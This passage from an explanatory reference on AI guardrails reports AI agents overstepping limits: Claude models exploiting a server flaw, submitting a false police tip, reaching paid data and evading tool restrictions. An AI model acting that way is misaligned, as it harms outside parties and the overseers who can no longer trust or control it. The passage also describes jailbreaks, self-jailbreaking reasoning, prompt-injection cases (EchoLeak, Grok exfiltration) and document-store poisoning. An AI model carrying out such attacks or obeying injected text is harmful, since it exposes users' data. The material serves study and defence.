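| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | LLaVA-Instruct (images and text) | 0% | 18.8% |

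The researchers used the same system prompt before and after each round of training, so a change of prompt can't explain the results. They also trained the Llama model with the officially recommended settings. More aggressive settings generally damaged safety more. Safety consistently fell further on malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning than in other categories.

A company could easily miss this. At a harmful rate of 16.1%, someone who tried five of the requests at random would see no reply of the worst kind about 42% of the time. Qi and colleagues imagine a business that turns a model into a tutor for high school students and relies on the original guardrails. The tutor might teach well and still give a student harmful material on some other subject. Filtering the training data for harmful content would not help, because the data contains none.

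They offer two possible explanations. The new training may overwrite what the model learned about refusing, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Or the examples, which reward only helpfulness, may lead the model to put more weight on being helpful and less on avoiding harm. Both explanations are consistent with refusals being shallow.

Mixing safety examples into the new data repaired part of the damage. When the researchers added 250 examples to Alpaca, the harmful rate of GPT-3.5 Turbo fell from 31.8% to 21.8%. With 500 examples it was 19.7%, and with 1,000 it was 22.1%, still about four times the original rate. They point out that the original model had learned safety from ratings of its own answers, whereas the added examples only trained it to copy safe answers.

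The researchers also recommend testing a model again after fine-tuning. This works better against accidents than attackers, because a company that weakens its model by mistake isn't trying to hide the damage. The researchers showed that an attacker can train a model to pass a standard safety test and still misbehave when given a secret signal.

Compression changes a model's weights too. To run a model on cheaper hardware, engineers may store each weight less precisely or remove some weights. If they test the compressed model only on ordinary tasks, they may not notice that it refuses harmful requests less reliably. For example, if compression raises the probability of a harmful first token from 0.001 to 0.01, harmful answers become about ten times as common, while ordinary answers may hardly change. The actual effect depends on the model, the method and the amount of compression, so a safety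 test of the original model can't replace a test of the compressed version.

### Reasoning that leads a model to comply

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer. Developers often train them on mathematics, science or code, which is also harmless material. In *Self-Jailbreaking*, Yong and Bach (2025) gave 313 plainly harmful, undisguised requests to a range of openly available reasoning models. These models gave harmful answers 60% to 95% of the time, compared with less than 5% for the models they were built from. These figures are not directly comparable with those from 2023, because Yong and Bach also counted milder answers as harmful.

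In 20% to 60% of the harmful answers, the reasoning contained at least one sentence that made the request seem acceptable, for instance by supposing an innocent purpose that the user had never mentioned. Yong and Bach call this self-jailbreaking. The models could still recognize harmful requests. In more than 85% of these cases, the reasoning also correctly described the request as harmful or illegal, and when asked to classify the requests, the models labelled 95% to 99% of them unsafe. The models also did not obviously copy this behavior from their training data. One of them, s1.1, was trained to reason on only 1,000 examples, and the researchers found none of the most common justifications in those examples.

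To test whether these self-jailbreaking sentences affected the answer, the researchers took 102 cases from a small version of s1.1. They stopped the model at each such sentence and had it write a different one, leaving the earlier reasoning unchanged. They then compared two signals in the model's activations, one for its tendency to comply and one for the perceived harmfulness of the request. The original sentences raised the compliance signal by 3.1 and lowered the harm signal by 2.9 on the researchers' scale, while the replacements changed them by only −0.2 and +0.1. When the researchers raised the harm signal after a self-jailbreaking sentence, the model refused more often.

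This is good evidence that the sentences matter, at least in one small model. But they can't be the whole cause, because many harmful answers contained none of them. The reasoning training had also made the model more inclined to comply before it wrote any reasoning steps.

This repair worked better than the one for ordinary fine-tuning. Yong and Bach added 50 examples of reasoning about safety rules to the training data of s1.1, and the retrained model refused over 95% of harmful requests without losing ability in mathematics and science. Excuses still appeared in the reasoning behind about 37% of its safe replies, but the model refused anyway. A monitor that treated every such excuse as a failure would therefore raise many false alarms.

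### Wear in ordinary use

Guardrails can also weaken without any change to the released weights. On 26 August 2025, OpenAI published *Helping people when they need it most*, a statement on its approach to users in mental or emotional distress. The company acknowledged that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as a conversation gets longer, as quoted in the article *After teen suicide, OpenAI claims it is "helping people when they need it most"*. ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline when someone first mentions intent, but give an answer that violates the company's safeguards after many messages over a long period.

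The article also covers a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, which alleges that ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times in its conversations with him, six times as often as he did. OpenAI's statement about long conversations does not depend on these allegations, and it is consistent with experiments in which models' resistance fell over several turns. Most of those experiments used a simulated attacker who deliberately steered the conversation. A distressed person may return to the same subject for hours with no such plan, and is then relying on the guardrail when it is weakest.

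OpenAI later worked on this weakness. Its *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) announced updates in May that help the model notice when risk builds gradually. Quantum Zeitgeist's *OpenAI Improves ChatGPT to Recognize Harmful Intent Over Time* reports that, in tests on GPT-5.5 Instant, safe responses improved by 52% in cases of possible harm to others and 39% in cases of suicide and self-harm. These gains are hard to interpret without the starting rates, since a relative improvement of 52% could mean a rise from 20% to about 30%, or from 60% to about 91%.

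Refusals also tend to be weaker in languages with little training data, a case of mismatched generalisation. People who write in such a language every day get the weaker guardrail from their first message, without looking for it. An average across languages can hide the problem. If 95% of harmful requests arrive in well-covered languages and 1% of those succeed, while 20% succeed in the remaining languages, the overall success rate is only about 2%. Repairs also need testing in each language. Yong and Bach worked mainly in English, so their 50 examples may not help users of other languages as much.

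### Agents that work around restrictions

An agent can break a rule through its actions as well as its writing. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on 9 October 2026, sorts such actions by Claude models into four categories. The models exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, reached data that required a fee or an access token, and got around limits in the tool they used to fetch web pages.

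Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic described most of this as "persistence", meaning that Claude "works around a restriction instead of stopping" when it can't complete a task as given. Here the task itself puts pressure on the guardrail. Training that rewards an agent for finishing difficult work may teach it to keep going when it should stop. The drive to finish would then compete with the restriction, much as innocent-looking instructions competed with refusal in Wei and colleagues' experiments.

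The case that drew the most attention is also the hardest to classify. Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. On 18 July it reached a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved homicide and submitted a false tip. The tip went into spam and never reached investigators. Anthropic discovered it on 28 September and told the police on 7 October, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026). The police called the delay unacceptable.

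Claude's instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) points out that they did not prohibit submitting forms. If those instructions were the only guardrail, the false tip exposed a gap in the rules and was not a bypass. If the model's training in honesty also counts as a guardrail, that guardrail failed. Anthropic thought Claude seemed to be producing example content rather than trying to mislead anyone. The model's evasion of limits in the page-fetching tool is a clearer bypass, because those limits were in place.

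Anthropic judged that the cases had minimal real-world impact, but Conrad Stosz of Transluce, an AI oversight lab, told TechCrunch that the disclosure showed the need for independent verification. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. The Straits Times also listed the White House among the organisations affected, but Anthropic's report mentions it only as having received a briefing.

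In response, Anthropic turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. It moved some public tests offline or stopped running them, and began moving internal agents onto centrally managed systems with stronger containment. It is also changing its training, but acknowledged that alignment training alone is not yet enough. In the company's tests, new blocking tools stopped every case in the report. That is encouraging but limited evidence, because the company already knew about those cases.

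Anthropic considered these actions much less severe than four earlier incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) traces those incidents to tests built by one outside partner. Claude was told that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the open internet. The models ran without the released versions' cybersecurity safeguards, as is standard in such tests, so the failure was in the test's isolation rather than in those safeguards. According to *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic has since added a classifier that watches for attempts to escape a test or unexpected internet access. It blocks the action before the tool runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

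OpenAI reported a related problem with an internal model designed to work alone for very long periods. During limited use in 2026, the model showed unwanted behaviour that earlier tests had missed. The company paused access, wrote new tests based on the behaviour, strengthened the safeguards and restored access under monitoring. It concluded that test conditions will never perfectly match real use, so developers also need limited releases that they can pause or reverse.

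### Causes and remedies

The cases have different causes, and in several of them more than one party contributed.

| Failure | Who caused it | Did anyone mean it? | Main remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberate jailbreak | User | Yes | Classifiers; monitoring; closing accounts |
| Wear in a long conversation | User, by talking at length; developer, by leaving the weakness | No | Assess risk across the whole conversation |
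| Weak refusals in some languages | Developer | No | Safety training and tests in those languages |
| Harmless fine-tuning or compression | Developer or business customer | No | Safety examples in fine-tuning data; a new safety test after either change |
| Self-jailbreaking | Model, after the developer's training | No | Examples of reasoning about safety |
| Access to outside systems during a misconfigured test | Test builder and model | No person did | Check isolation; block escape attempts |
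| Working around a restriction | Model | No person did, though the model acted to finish its task | Limit what tools can do; train the model to stop |

Blocking hostile users does not fix a guardrail that weakens in ordinary use. If a service handles ten million conversations a day and one innocent conversation in 100,000 ends in a harmful answer, it fails 100 times a day. Closing every attacker's account would prevent none of these failures, while making the model ten times as reliable in long conversations would reduce them to ten. Closing the accounts of the innocent users would punish them for a flaw in the developer's system, and might deprive a person in crisis of a source of help.

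Accidental failures are in one respect easier to fix than those caused by attackers, because ordinary users don't look for a new weakness once the developer closes the old one. A fix that works in ordinary use should therefore keep working until the model or the way people use it changes. Persistent agents are a partial exception, because an agent that is blocked may try another route to the same goal.

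Some guardrails help against both accidents and attacks. An output classifier can stop a harmful answer whether the user was malicious, distressed or curious. But it has to detect the harm, and an agent may cause harm through an action that looks routine.

### Whether "bypass" is the right word

One could object that these are plain defects. When a bridge collapses under normal traffic, nobody would say that the drivers bypassed its safety features. Calling a failed guardrail a bypass could suggest that the guardrail worked and somebody got around it, which shifts attention from the company that built it to the person using it.

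These failures are defects, but that term is too broad because it also covers a chatbot getting a sum wrong. An "accidental bypass" is a defect that lets through something a guardrail was meant to stop. Such defects need safety tests that a general quality check would not include. The term doesn't apply to the false police tip, because no guardrail covered that action.

The same weakness can cause both accidents and attacks. Qi and colleagues warn that attackers could deliberately look for the harmless training data that most weakens a model's refusals. A developer that classifies accidental failures as general quality problems might miss an early warning of such an attack. It may also be unable to tell accidents from attacks in its records, because honest users often reword blocked requests, just as attackers do. A reworded request was also part of the dispute over Fable 5.

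Calling the failure accidental only partly answers the worry about blame, since an accident can still be somebody's fault. Qi and colleagues thought it unclear, under the law in 2023, whether anyone would be liable if a customer's fine-tuning removed a model's safety measures and the model then caused harm. The developer could point to the customer's changes, and the customer could say it had trusted the developer's guardrails. They advised that a company making a tutoring app for children should invest as much in safety as the original developer did.

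## What prompt injection is, and how it differs from a jailbreak

In the deliberate jailbreaks described so far, the person who typed the text wanted the forbidden result. A prompt injection can come from someone the user has never met, who wrote a web page or email that the model later reads. Text counts as an injection when it overrides the instructions of someone with more authority than its source. The developer normally has the most authority, the user has less, and retrieved content has none of its own. A direct injection is user text that overrides the developer's instructions, while an indirect injection is retrieved content that overrides the instructions of the user or the developer.

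### Discovery and naming

In early May 2022, Preamble, a small AI safety company, was testing GPT-3, then OpenAI's main language model. The company's staff found that a suitably worded user message could override every instruction they had given the model beforehand, according to Preamble's *5 Years of Defending AI*. Preamble reported this privately to OpenAI on 3 May, as it later disclosed in *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3* (2022). Ten days after the report, the Twitter user @himbodhisattva asked whether services built on GPT-3 might be open to a "prompt-injection attack".

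The problem became widely known in September, when Riley Goodside posted examples on Twitter. Goodside had asked GPT-3 to translate English text into French. The text contained an instruction to write something else, and GPT-3 followed the instruction instead of translating it. Goodside then added a warning to the request that the text might contain such tricks, but GPT-3 still followed the instruction.

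The software developer Simon Willison proposed the name "prompt injection" the next day in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (Willison, 2022). He argued that it was a security flaw as well as a curiosity, because companies were already building products by joining their own instructions to whatever a customer typed. Three days later, a recruitment company released a Twitter bot built this way, and strangers were soon giving it new instructions. Willison at first thought the name was new, but he later credited @himbodhisattva with coining it four months earlier (Willison, 2025).

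Preamble made its report public later that September. In a comment under Schneier's *Prompt injection extraction attacks against AI systems* (2022), its co-founder Jonathan Cefalu claimed that Preamble had discovered the attack first and said it was now in the news and in real use. The dates of the private report come from Preamble itself. Learn Prompting's *Prompt Injection vs. Jailbreaking* treats the company's finding as an independent discovery and credits Goodside with publicising the attack first.

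These early examples were all direct injections. In *Not what you've signed up for* (February 2023), Greshake, Endres and colleagues considered attacks by someone other than the person typing. Chatbots had begun to search the web and read documents, so an attacker could leave instructions where a model was likely to find them. The researchers called this indirect prompt injection.

They tested it on assistants they had built, mostly on GPT-4, with mock tools for searching, sending email and keeping notes. They also tested Bing Chat, Microsoft's search chatbot, which could read the page open in a user's browser. They used pages stored on their own computers to avoid exposing anyone else.

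In one test, the page instructed Bing Chat to find out the reader's real name without arousing suspicion, but did not specify how. One of the researchers, playing a journalist, asked about the next day's weather. The chatbot answered, moved on to plans and work, and then asked whether the journalist wrote under a pen name. Once it had the journalist's name, the chatbot urged the journalist to follow a link containing that name, which would have passed it to whoever ran the site. In most of the researchers' demonstrations, an injected instruction kept its effect for the rest of the conversation.

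These were selected demonstrations, so they showed that indirect injection was possible but not how often it would work. The technique was less effective against GitHub Copilot, a tool that suggests code to programmers. Injections there depended heavily on the surrounding code and were much less effective in larger programs.

### A page with an instruction in it

Suppose a user asks an assistant to summarise a web page about growing tomatoes. The page's owner has added a line at the bottom asking AI systems to end any summary by recommending the local gardening club.

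The software around the model fetches the page, removes the layout and places the remaining text in the model's input, along with the system prompt and the user's request. Any markers the software adds to show where the page begins and ends become tokens in the same sequence as the rest of the input.

When the summary is nearly finished, the model could reasonably mention that the page promotes a gardening club, treating the owner's line as content to report, or recommend the club, treating the line as an instruction to follow. Both continuations fit the text so far, and no token reliably distinguishes the owner's request from the user's.

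The result is therefore probabilistic. If the model has a 10% chance of recommending the club, about one reader in ten gets an advertisement and may take it for the assistant's own advice. Training might reduce the chance to 0.1%, but a million summaries would still contain about 1,000 advertisements.

Teaching the model to ignore every instruction in a page would make it less useful. Someone who wants a recipe in metric units needs the model to rewrite the instructions, while someone installing a program may want it to follow the manual. How the model should treat instructions depends on what the user wants, which it has to work out from the text. Preamble points out that the training to follow instructions that made the models useful also introduced the weakness.

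Markers around the page help less than one might expect. Charles Ye, Jasmine Cui and Dylan Hadfield-Menell found that models judge who wrote a passage more by its style than by the markers around it, as Willison reports in *15 posts tagged "jailbreaking"*. When the researchers reworded attacks to look less like text from a privileged part of the input, the average success rate fell from 61% to 10%, although a human reader would have seen little difference in meaning. Models seem to form some idea of who is speaking, but they base it partly on style, which an attacker can fake.

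A prompt injection can happen without an attacker. Willison's collection of posts, *Prompt injection*, describes a demonstration chatbot that answered questions using the documentation for one of his programs. When asked about the meaning of life, it replied in the character of a gerbil. The documentation included an example in which a user asked a model to play a gerbil. The chatbot's search always returned the closest passages, however irrelevant, and this example was the closest match to the question. The model acted on the example instead of treating it as documentation. Willison calls this an accidental indirect prompt injection.

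### The comparison with SQL injection

Willison named the attack after SQL injection, a flaw found in websites since the 1990s. SQL is a language for giving commands to databases. A carelessly written website builds a command by pasting in whatever a visitor types, with quotation marks around it to show that it is data. A visitor named O'Brien can cause an error by accident, because the database may read the apostrophe as the closing quotation mark and "Brien" as part of the command. An attacker can use the same flaw to add their own command, such as one that deletes a table of customers.

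Developers can prevent this with parameterised queries. The website gives the database a command with an empty slot and supplies the visitor's text separately. The text in the slot cannot change the command, so the database treats O'Brien as a name and would treat an attacker's command the same way. This protection doesn't depend on recognising attacks, so it works equally well against new ones.

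In 2022, Willison hoped for something similar for language models, with one parameter for the instructions and another for the data. A reader pointed out that one version of GPT-3 already accepted the two separately, but injections in the data still worked. Separating them in the interface doesn't help if the model then processes them as the same kind of text. By April 2023, Willison had concluded that the idea was extremely difficult, if not impossible, to implement with the current design of language models.

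The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) once speculated that prompt injection might become the "SQL injection of the future", according to Malwarebytes' *Prompt injection is a problem that may never be fixed, warns NCSC* (2025). In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025), David C, the centre's technical director for platforms research, warns against relying on the comparison because a database has separate ways of handling instructions and data, which a parameterised query can enforce. A language model has no such separation, and training it to favour some text, or highlighting which text is data, is only an attempt to impose one.

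David C gives the example of a system that scores job applications. The recruiter instructs the system to judge whether a CV meets the requirements, and the system should treat the CV only as data. If a candidate hides an instruction to approve the CV in its text, the model may follow it. A parameterised query would keep the CV as data whatever it contained, but language models have no equivalent.

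David C suggests thinking of the model as a "confused deputy" instead. In computer security, this is a program that someone with fewer privileges tricks into using its privileges on their behalf. For example, an ordinary user might trick a backup program that can read every file on a computer into copying a colleague's private files. Engineers can fix that program by making it check the user's permissions before copying anything. A language model cannot reliably tell whose request it is acting on, so David C calls it "inherently confusable". Developers should therefore also limit what a confused model could do, and avoid using one where they cannot accept the remaining risk.

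Zhou and colleagues reach a similar diagnosis. They describe five boundaries in an AI service between parties that do not trust each other, such as two customers sharing the same hardware. One of these boundaries is inside the model's input and separates the developer's instructions, the user's text and retrieved content. They say it is the only one of the five that current models have no place to enforce.

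Willison and David C differ mainly over how useful it is to compare prompt injection to SQL injection. In August 2025, Willison's *The Lethal Trifecta* still described prompt injection as SQL injection with prompts, because both result from joining trusted instructions to untrusted input. David C does not dispute that resemblance, but worries that experienced web developers will wrongly assume prompt injection can be fixed as completely as SQL injection.

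David C's forecast that prompt injection may never be completely fixed is based on how today's models work, and a different design might keep instructions and data apart. The history of SQL injection is still a reason to act early. Those attacks peaked around 2010, when many websites already depended on SQL databases and few had protected themselves, even though a complete fix was possible. Developers are now adding language models to most kinds of software, although prompt injection has no complete fix.

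### Three ways to use the terms

People disagree about how prompt injection relates to jailbreaking. Willison argued in 2024 that an attack is a prompt injection only if it works by mixing trusted and untrusted text. On this view, jailbreaking means trying to defeat the safety measures built into the model. The two can overlap, because an attacker can use an injection to jailbreak a model.

Others classify jailbreaking as a kind of prompt injection. According to Pillar Security's *The terminology problem causing security teams real risks*, two widely used catalogues of security risks do this: the 2025 list by OWASP, which publishes guidance on software security, and MITRE ATLAS, which covers attacks on AI systems. This has some logic, since both attacks use crafted input to change a model's behaviour. Sander Schulhoff, who runs Learn Prompting, used to agree but changed his mind after an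 online discussion that included Goodside, Willison and Greshake. He now reserves "injection" for overriding a developer's instructions and "jailbreaking" for getting past a model's safety mechanisms.

A third usage defines injection by an attack's method and jailbreaking by its result. An attack is an injection if it works by making the model obey someone with too little authority, and a jailbreak if it produces something a guardrail was meant to stop, so the same attack can be both. Zhou and colleagues come close to this usage when they distinguish direct from indirect injection by the boundary each crosses, and describe a jailbreak by the provider policy it breaks.

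The three usages classify four simple cases as follows.

| Case | Injection requires mixed text | Jailbreaking is a kind of injection | Injection is a route, jailbreaking a goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| A user gets forbidden content from a chatbot whose training should have prevented it | Jailbreak | Jailbreak, and therefore injection | Jailbreak |
| A user overrides a shop assistant's rules | Injection | Injection | Direct injection; also a jailbreak if the rule was a guardrail |
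| A web page makes an assistant steal a reader's data | Injection | Injection | Indirect injection |
| A web page makes an assistant produce forbidden content | Both | Jailbreak, and therefore injection | Indirect injection that achieves a jailbreak |

#### A user seeking forbidden content

Suppose a user disguises a request for dangerous instructions, and the chatbot answers. If the prohibition came from refusal training, the attack did not need to override any developer text. Under both Willison's usage and the route-and-goal reading, this is a jailbreak, not an injection. Calling it an injection would suggest that the developer should look for a weakness in how the product combines text from different sources, when the same request might have worked on the model alone.

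If the prohibition was only in the system prompt, the attack was a direct injection as well as a jailbreak, because the user's text overrode an instruction from the developer. Willison notes that many chat products put safety rules in the system prompt, which is one reason people find the terms hard to separate.

#### A user overriding a shop assistant's rules

A garden shop might instruct its assistant to discuss only garden tools and never to promise a discount. If a customer gets it to write a poem about the sea, this is an injection under all three usages. Learn Prompting gives a similar example, a website that recommends books based on a visitor's description of their personality. The visitor can enter an instruction instead of a description, and the model may follow it.

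Whether the discount counts as a jailbreak depends on the definition. Under Willison's definition, getting the assistant to promise one is not a jailbreak, because the safety measures built into the model don't cover discounts. The route-and-goal reading does count it, because the shop had a rule meant to stop that output. This use of "jailbreak" is much wider than most people would expect, but the shop may care far more about an unauthorised discount than about a rude joke that the model's training was supposed to prevent.

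The poem is harder to classify. If the shop limited the assistant's topics to avoid bad publicity, the limit was a guardrail and the poem is also a jailbreak. If the shop only meant to describe the assistant's job, the poem is an injection but not a jailbreak.

#### A web page stealing a reader's data

The test in which Bing Chat tried to learn a journalist's name counts as an injection under all three usages. Grouping it with jailbreaks can obscure the fact that the user is the victim here, rather than the attacker as in an ordinary jailbreak. Zhou and colleagues observe that researchers assume a malicious user when they study jailbreaks, but a malicious third party and a harmless user when they study prompt injection.

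The difference also affects which defences work. A request to forward a company's sales figures is ordinary when it comes from the sales director. A detector trained on jailbreaks looks for signs of forbidden content and would find none, even if the request came from a stranger's email. Willison therefore warns against buying a jailbreak detector to protect against injection. Pillar Security, which also sells security products, complains that vendors advertise protection against prompt injection without specifying which attacks they mean.

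People who object to guardrails also have a reason to care about prompt injection, although Willison has seen them dismiss it because they want models without safety filters. Even someone who wants a model to answer every question wouldn't want an assistant to send their password reset emails to strangers.

#### A web page causing forbidden content

Greshake and colleagues saw an example of this in Bing Chat. The service ended the conversation when a user typed a known kind of jailbreak, but the model followed similar text that reached it through a web page. Another guardrail deleted some plainly forbidden answers while the chatbot was still writing them, but the model continued to follow the page's instructions in later replies.

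The route-and-goal reading is the most useful one here. Bing Chat had a guardrail against the goal, but it checked incoming text on only one of the routes to that goal. If jailbreaking is just a kind of injection, both the typed attack and the one from the page count as injection, so a report needs more terms to explain why one failed and the other succeeded. Willison's usage describes the case equally well, since it allows an attack to be both an injection and a jailbreak.

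### The reading used here and its weaknesses

This reference uses the route-and-goal reading, which separates how the text gained control in an incident from what the model then did. This reading also fits a broad definition of guardrails, which includes a shop's rules as well as the model maker's.

The most serious problem with this distinction is that resistance to injection is itself a guardrail. Developers train models to ignore instructions in retrieved content, so every successful indirect injection against such a model bypasses a guardrail. Taken literally, the distinction would count all of these injections as jailbreaks and no longer separate the two. To avoid this, an injection also counts as a jailbreak only if it bypasses a guardrail on the output or action itself. Sending sales figures to a colleague is normally allowed, so a stranger who gets an assistant to do so through an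 email has carried out an injection but not a jailbreak. If the company had forbidden the assistant to send those figures to anyone, the attack would be both.

This repair makes the classification depend on details that outsiders often cannot see. Two chatbots might give the same forbidden answer to the same message, one because its refusal training failed and the other because the user overrode its system prompt. Both failures are jailbreaks, but only the second is also a direct injection. A researcher who sees only the answers can recognize both jailbreaks but may not be able to tell which one was also an injection.

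Classifying an attack as an indirect injection, a jailbreak or both does not identify the victim. A user might put instructions on a web page and then ask an assistant to read it, hoping to avoid a filter on typed messages. This attack is both an indirect injection and a jailbreak, and it would still be both if a stranger had written the page to harm the user. Incident reports therefore need to state separately who wrote the text and who wanted the result.

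Some manipulation involves no instruction. If someone fills a company's reference documents with false statements, a model may repeat them while doing what its user asked. Zhou and colleagues list this poisoning separately from prompt injection. The boundary is not always clear, because falsely telling an agent that a manager has already approved a payment might influence it as effectively as ordering it to pay.

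A recent case is hard to classify under any of the three usages. When a long task fills the model's input space, an agent may replace the earlier material with a summary and continue from that. OpenAI caught some models in training using these summaries to subvert themselves. Willison discusses this as self-generated prompt injection in *163 posts tagged "prompt-injection"*. The same model wrote and read the text, so no outsider crossed a boundary. One could call the summary untrusted because neither the developer nor the user wrote it, but an agent needs to rely on its own summaries to finish a long task.

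## Injection through retrieved content, and the defences against it

An agent that obeys a stranger's instruction doesn't always cause harm. If it can only write a summary for its user, the worst outcome is a bad summary. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) describes three conditions that together let an attacker steal a user's data through an injection: the agent has access to private data, reads untrusted content, and can send information out.

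Many useful products meet all three conditions. An email assistant meets two as soon as it opens an inbox, because the inbox holds private messages and anyone can add to it. The remaining condition, a way to send data out, is easier to overlook because anything that contacts an outside server meets it, including loading a picture or offering a link for the user to click. Willison's example is a connector for GitHub, a site where programmers store code. This one tool could read public problem reports filed by strangers, read private code, and publish changes.

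These conditions apply to theft, and other harms may need fewer of them. In July 2026, Håkon Måløy disclosed that hidden instructions in a Word document could make Microsoft 365 Copilot change the figures in a report and copy the same instructions into the finished file, according to The Hacker News, a security news site. The attack did not require sending any data outside the company. Måløy had told Microsoft about the problem 144 days earlier. Microsoft had since made two changes, but reworded instructions still worked.

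### Cases in Copilot and Grok

Microsoft 365 Copilot can search a company's email, files and chats to answer an employee's questions. In January 2025, the security firm Aim Labs told Microsoft that one email from an outsider could make Copilot leak data without the recipient clicking on anything. The flaw, which Aim called EchoLeak, exposed chat histories, stored documents and Teams conversations, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft Copilot's own default configuration exposed users*. Copilot's default settings had left most organisations vulnerable. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May, so customers had nothing to install. The company found no evidence that anyone had exploited it. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) reproduces the public record, which rates the severity at 9.3 out of 10.

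Willison (2025), in *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, recognised the three conditions at once. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, found that the attack got past three Microsoft defences: an injection detector, a link filter and a restriction on which sites Copilot's page could contact. They recommend stricter versions of these, and access rules based on where a piece of text came from.

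The August 2026 case concerned the consumer version of Copilot. The security firm Varonis reported it to Microsoft in December 2025, and Microsoft released the fix on 18 August, about eight months later. According to Sri Lanka CERT's *Microsoft Copilot Personal One-Click Data Exfiltration Vulnerability (CoSnitch)* (2026), an attacker could have obtained emails, calendar events, names and summaries of stored files, past conversations, and the notes Copilot keeps about its user. Microsoft rated the severity at 8.8, said it had fully mitigated the flaw, and recorded no exploitation.

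In this attack, one click on a link placed the attacker's text in the user's session as if the user had typed it. A defence that treats web pages and emails as untrusted could miss this text because it arrives as user input. Varonis also found a way for a summarised web page to add lasting entries to Copilot's memory.

Press accounts differ on which product had the flaw. Ars Technica's *Grok exfiltrates user data when malicious instructions are encrypted* (2026) refers to Microsoft 365 Copilot for enterprise and a password in a user's inbox. Microsoft's advisory lists only the web version of Copilot, and The Hacker News notes that Varonis did not report the same behaviour in the enterprise product.

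The same week, the security firm Adversa AI showed that when a user asked xAI's chatbot Grok to summarise a web page, the page could make it send out the user's name, approximate location, subscription tier and messages from the current conversation. Grok did not ask for confirmation or show a warning. The attack did not require a connected inbox because the conversation itself supplied the private data.

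Adversa reported the problem to xAI on 3 June. According to Cyber Security News, xAI acknowledged the report but gave no date for a fix, and did not answer follow-up messages in August. Adversa reproduced the attack on 19 August, and Ars Technica reported the next day that it still worked. Roughly 40% of about 20 attempts since June had succeeded. The failures came from errors in the attack's method, not from a guardrail. With so few attempts, the true success rate could plausibly be between about 20% and 65%.

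Security researchers found all of these flaws, and none of the reports describes a real victim. The cases show that theft was possible in widely used products, but not how often it happens. Willison's 2025 article lists 14 earlier examples of such flaws, from ChatGPT in April 2023 to OpenAI's Operator agent in February 2025. Vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by blocking the route by which stolen data could leave.

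Blocking one route for data theft does not make the model harder to fool. After the EchoLeak fix, Varonis found a flaw in consumer Copilot, which Microsoft patched in January 2026, and then another in Microsoft 365 Copilot, which The Next Web covered in June. Microsoft rated the second flaw critical, although its numerical score was only 6.5 because the victim had to click a link.

### Poisoned document stores

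Many companies use retrieval-augmented generation, in which software retrieves relevant passages from a store of documents and gives them to the model before it answers. This helps with facts too recent or too specialised for the model to have learned. But someone who can add documents to the store may be able to change the model's answers.

*PoisonedRAG* (2024) reports that planting five texts per question in databases of millions of texts produced the attacker's chosen answer 90% of the time, and that the defences it tested were insufficient. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) limited the attacker to one planted text per question and reports better results than existing attacks. A large database offers little protection because the model reads only the few passages retrieved for each question.

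Both studies used target questions chosen in advance, so the 90% success rate applies to those questions, and answers to other questions could remain correct. The attacker also needs a way to add text to the store, which is easy when it collects public web pages and harder when a few employees maintain it.

An assistant's memory is also a small document store, and businesses have tried to influence it. In February 2026, Microsoft's security researchers identified 31 companies in 14 industries whose web links carried instructions for AI assistants. The Hacker News describes links that make an assistant record the company as a trusted source, which could bias its later recommendations. No data leaves the account, and the user may never learn why the assistant recommends one supplier over others.

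### Marking untrusted text

Developers can change how the software presents retrieved content without changing the model. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler et al., 2026) describes two common methods. Spotlighting marks or encodes untrusted text so that its origin stands out. Sandwiching repeats the user's task after the untrusted text, so that the real request comes last. Both add little overhead, typically some extra tokens.

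They rely on the model acting on the distinction once it can detect it. Anthropic and the Swiss university EPFL found some support for this when they tested instructions that spread from one agent to the next through files the agents keep between sessions. According to The Hacker News, a one-paragraph warning in the system prompt almost stopped all the tested instructions from spreading. Goodside's warning to GPT-3 had failed in 2022, so models seem to have become better at using such warnings.

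However, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell found that models still tend to judge who wrote a passage by its style, which an attacker controls. Developers also have to mark every route by which text arrives. In July 2026, the firm Manifold Security reported that Microsoft's connector for Azure DevOps, a service for managing software projects, protected some kinds of retrieved text but not the descriptions of proposed code changes. Anyone who could write such a description could influence a reviewer's agent.

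### Training a ranking of instructions

Marks are more useful if the model has learned what to do with them. Developers can train a model on examples in which two sources conflict, and reward it for following the one with more authority. Researchers call this ranking of sources an instruction hierarchy. The training also needs examples where the lower-ranked text is harmless and relevant, or the model may learn to ignore documents that its user wants it to use.

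Peters-Gill and colleagues measured how well five models resisted injections with no outside defence. They adapted AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, banking, travel and messaging tasks in which some of the retrieved text contains injections. Their version divides each task among several agents. They tested each model on 949 task-injection pairs.

| Model | Attacks that succeeded | Harmless tasks completed when there was no attack |
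|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 78.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 76.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 27.8% |
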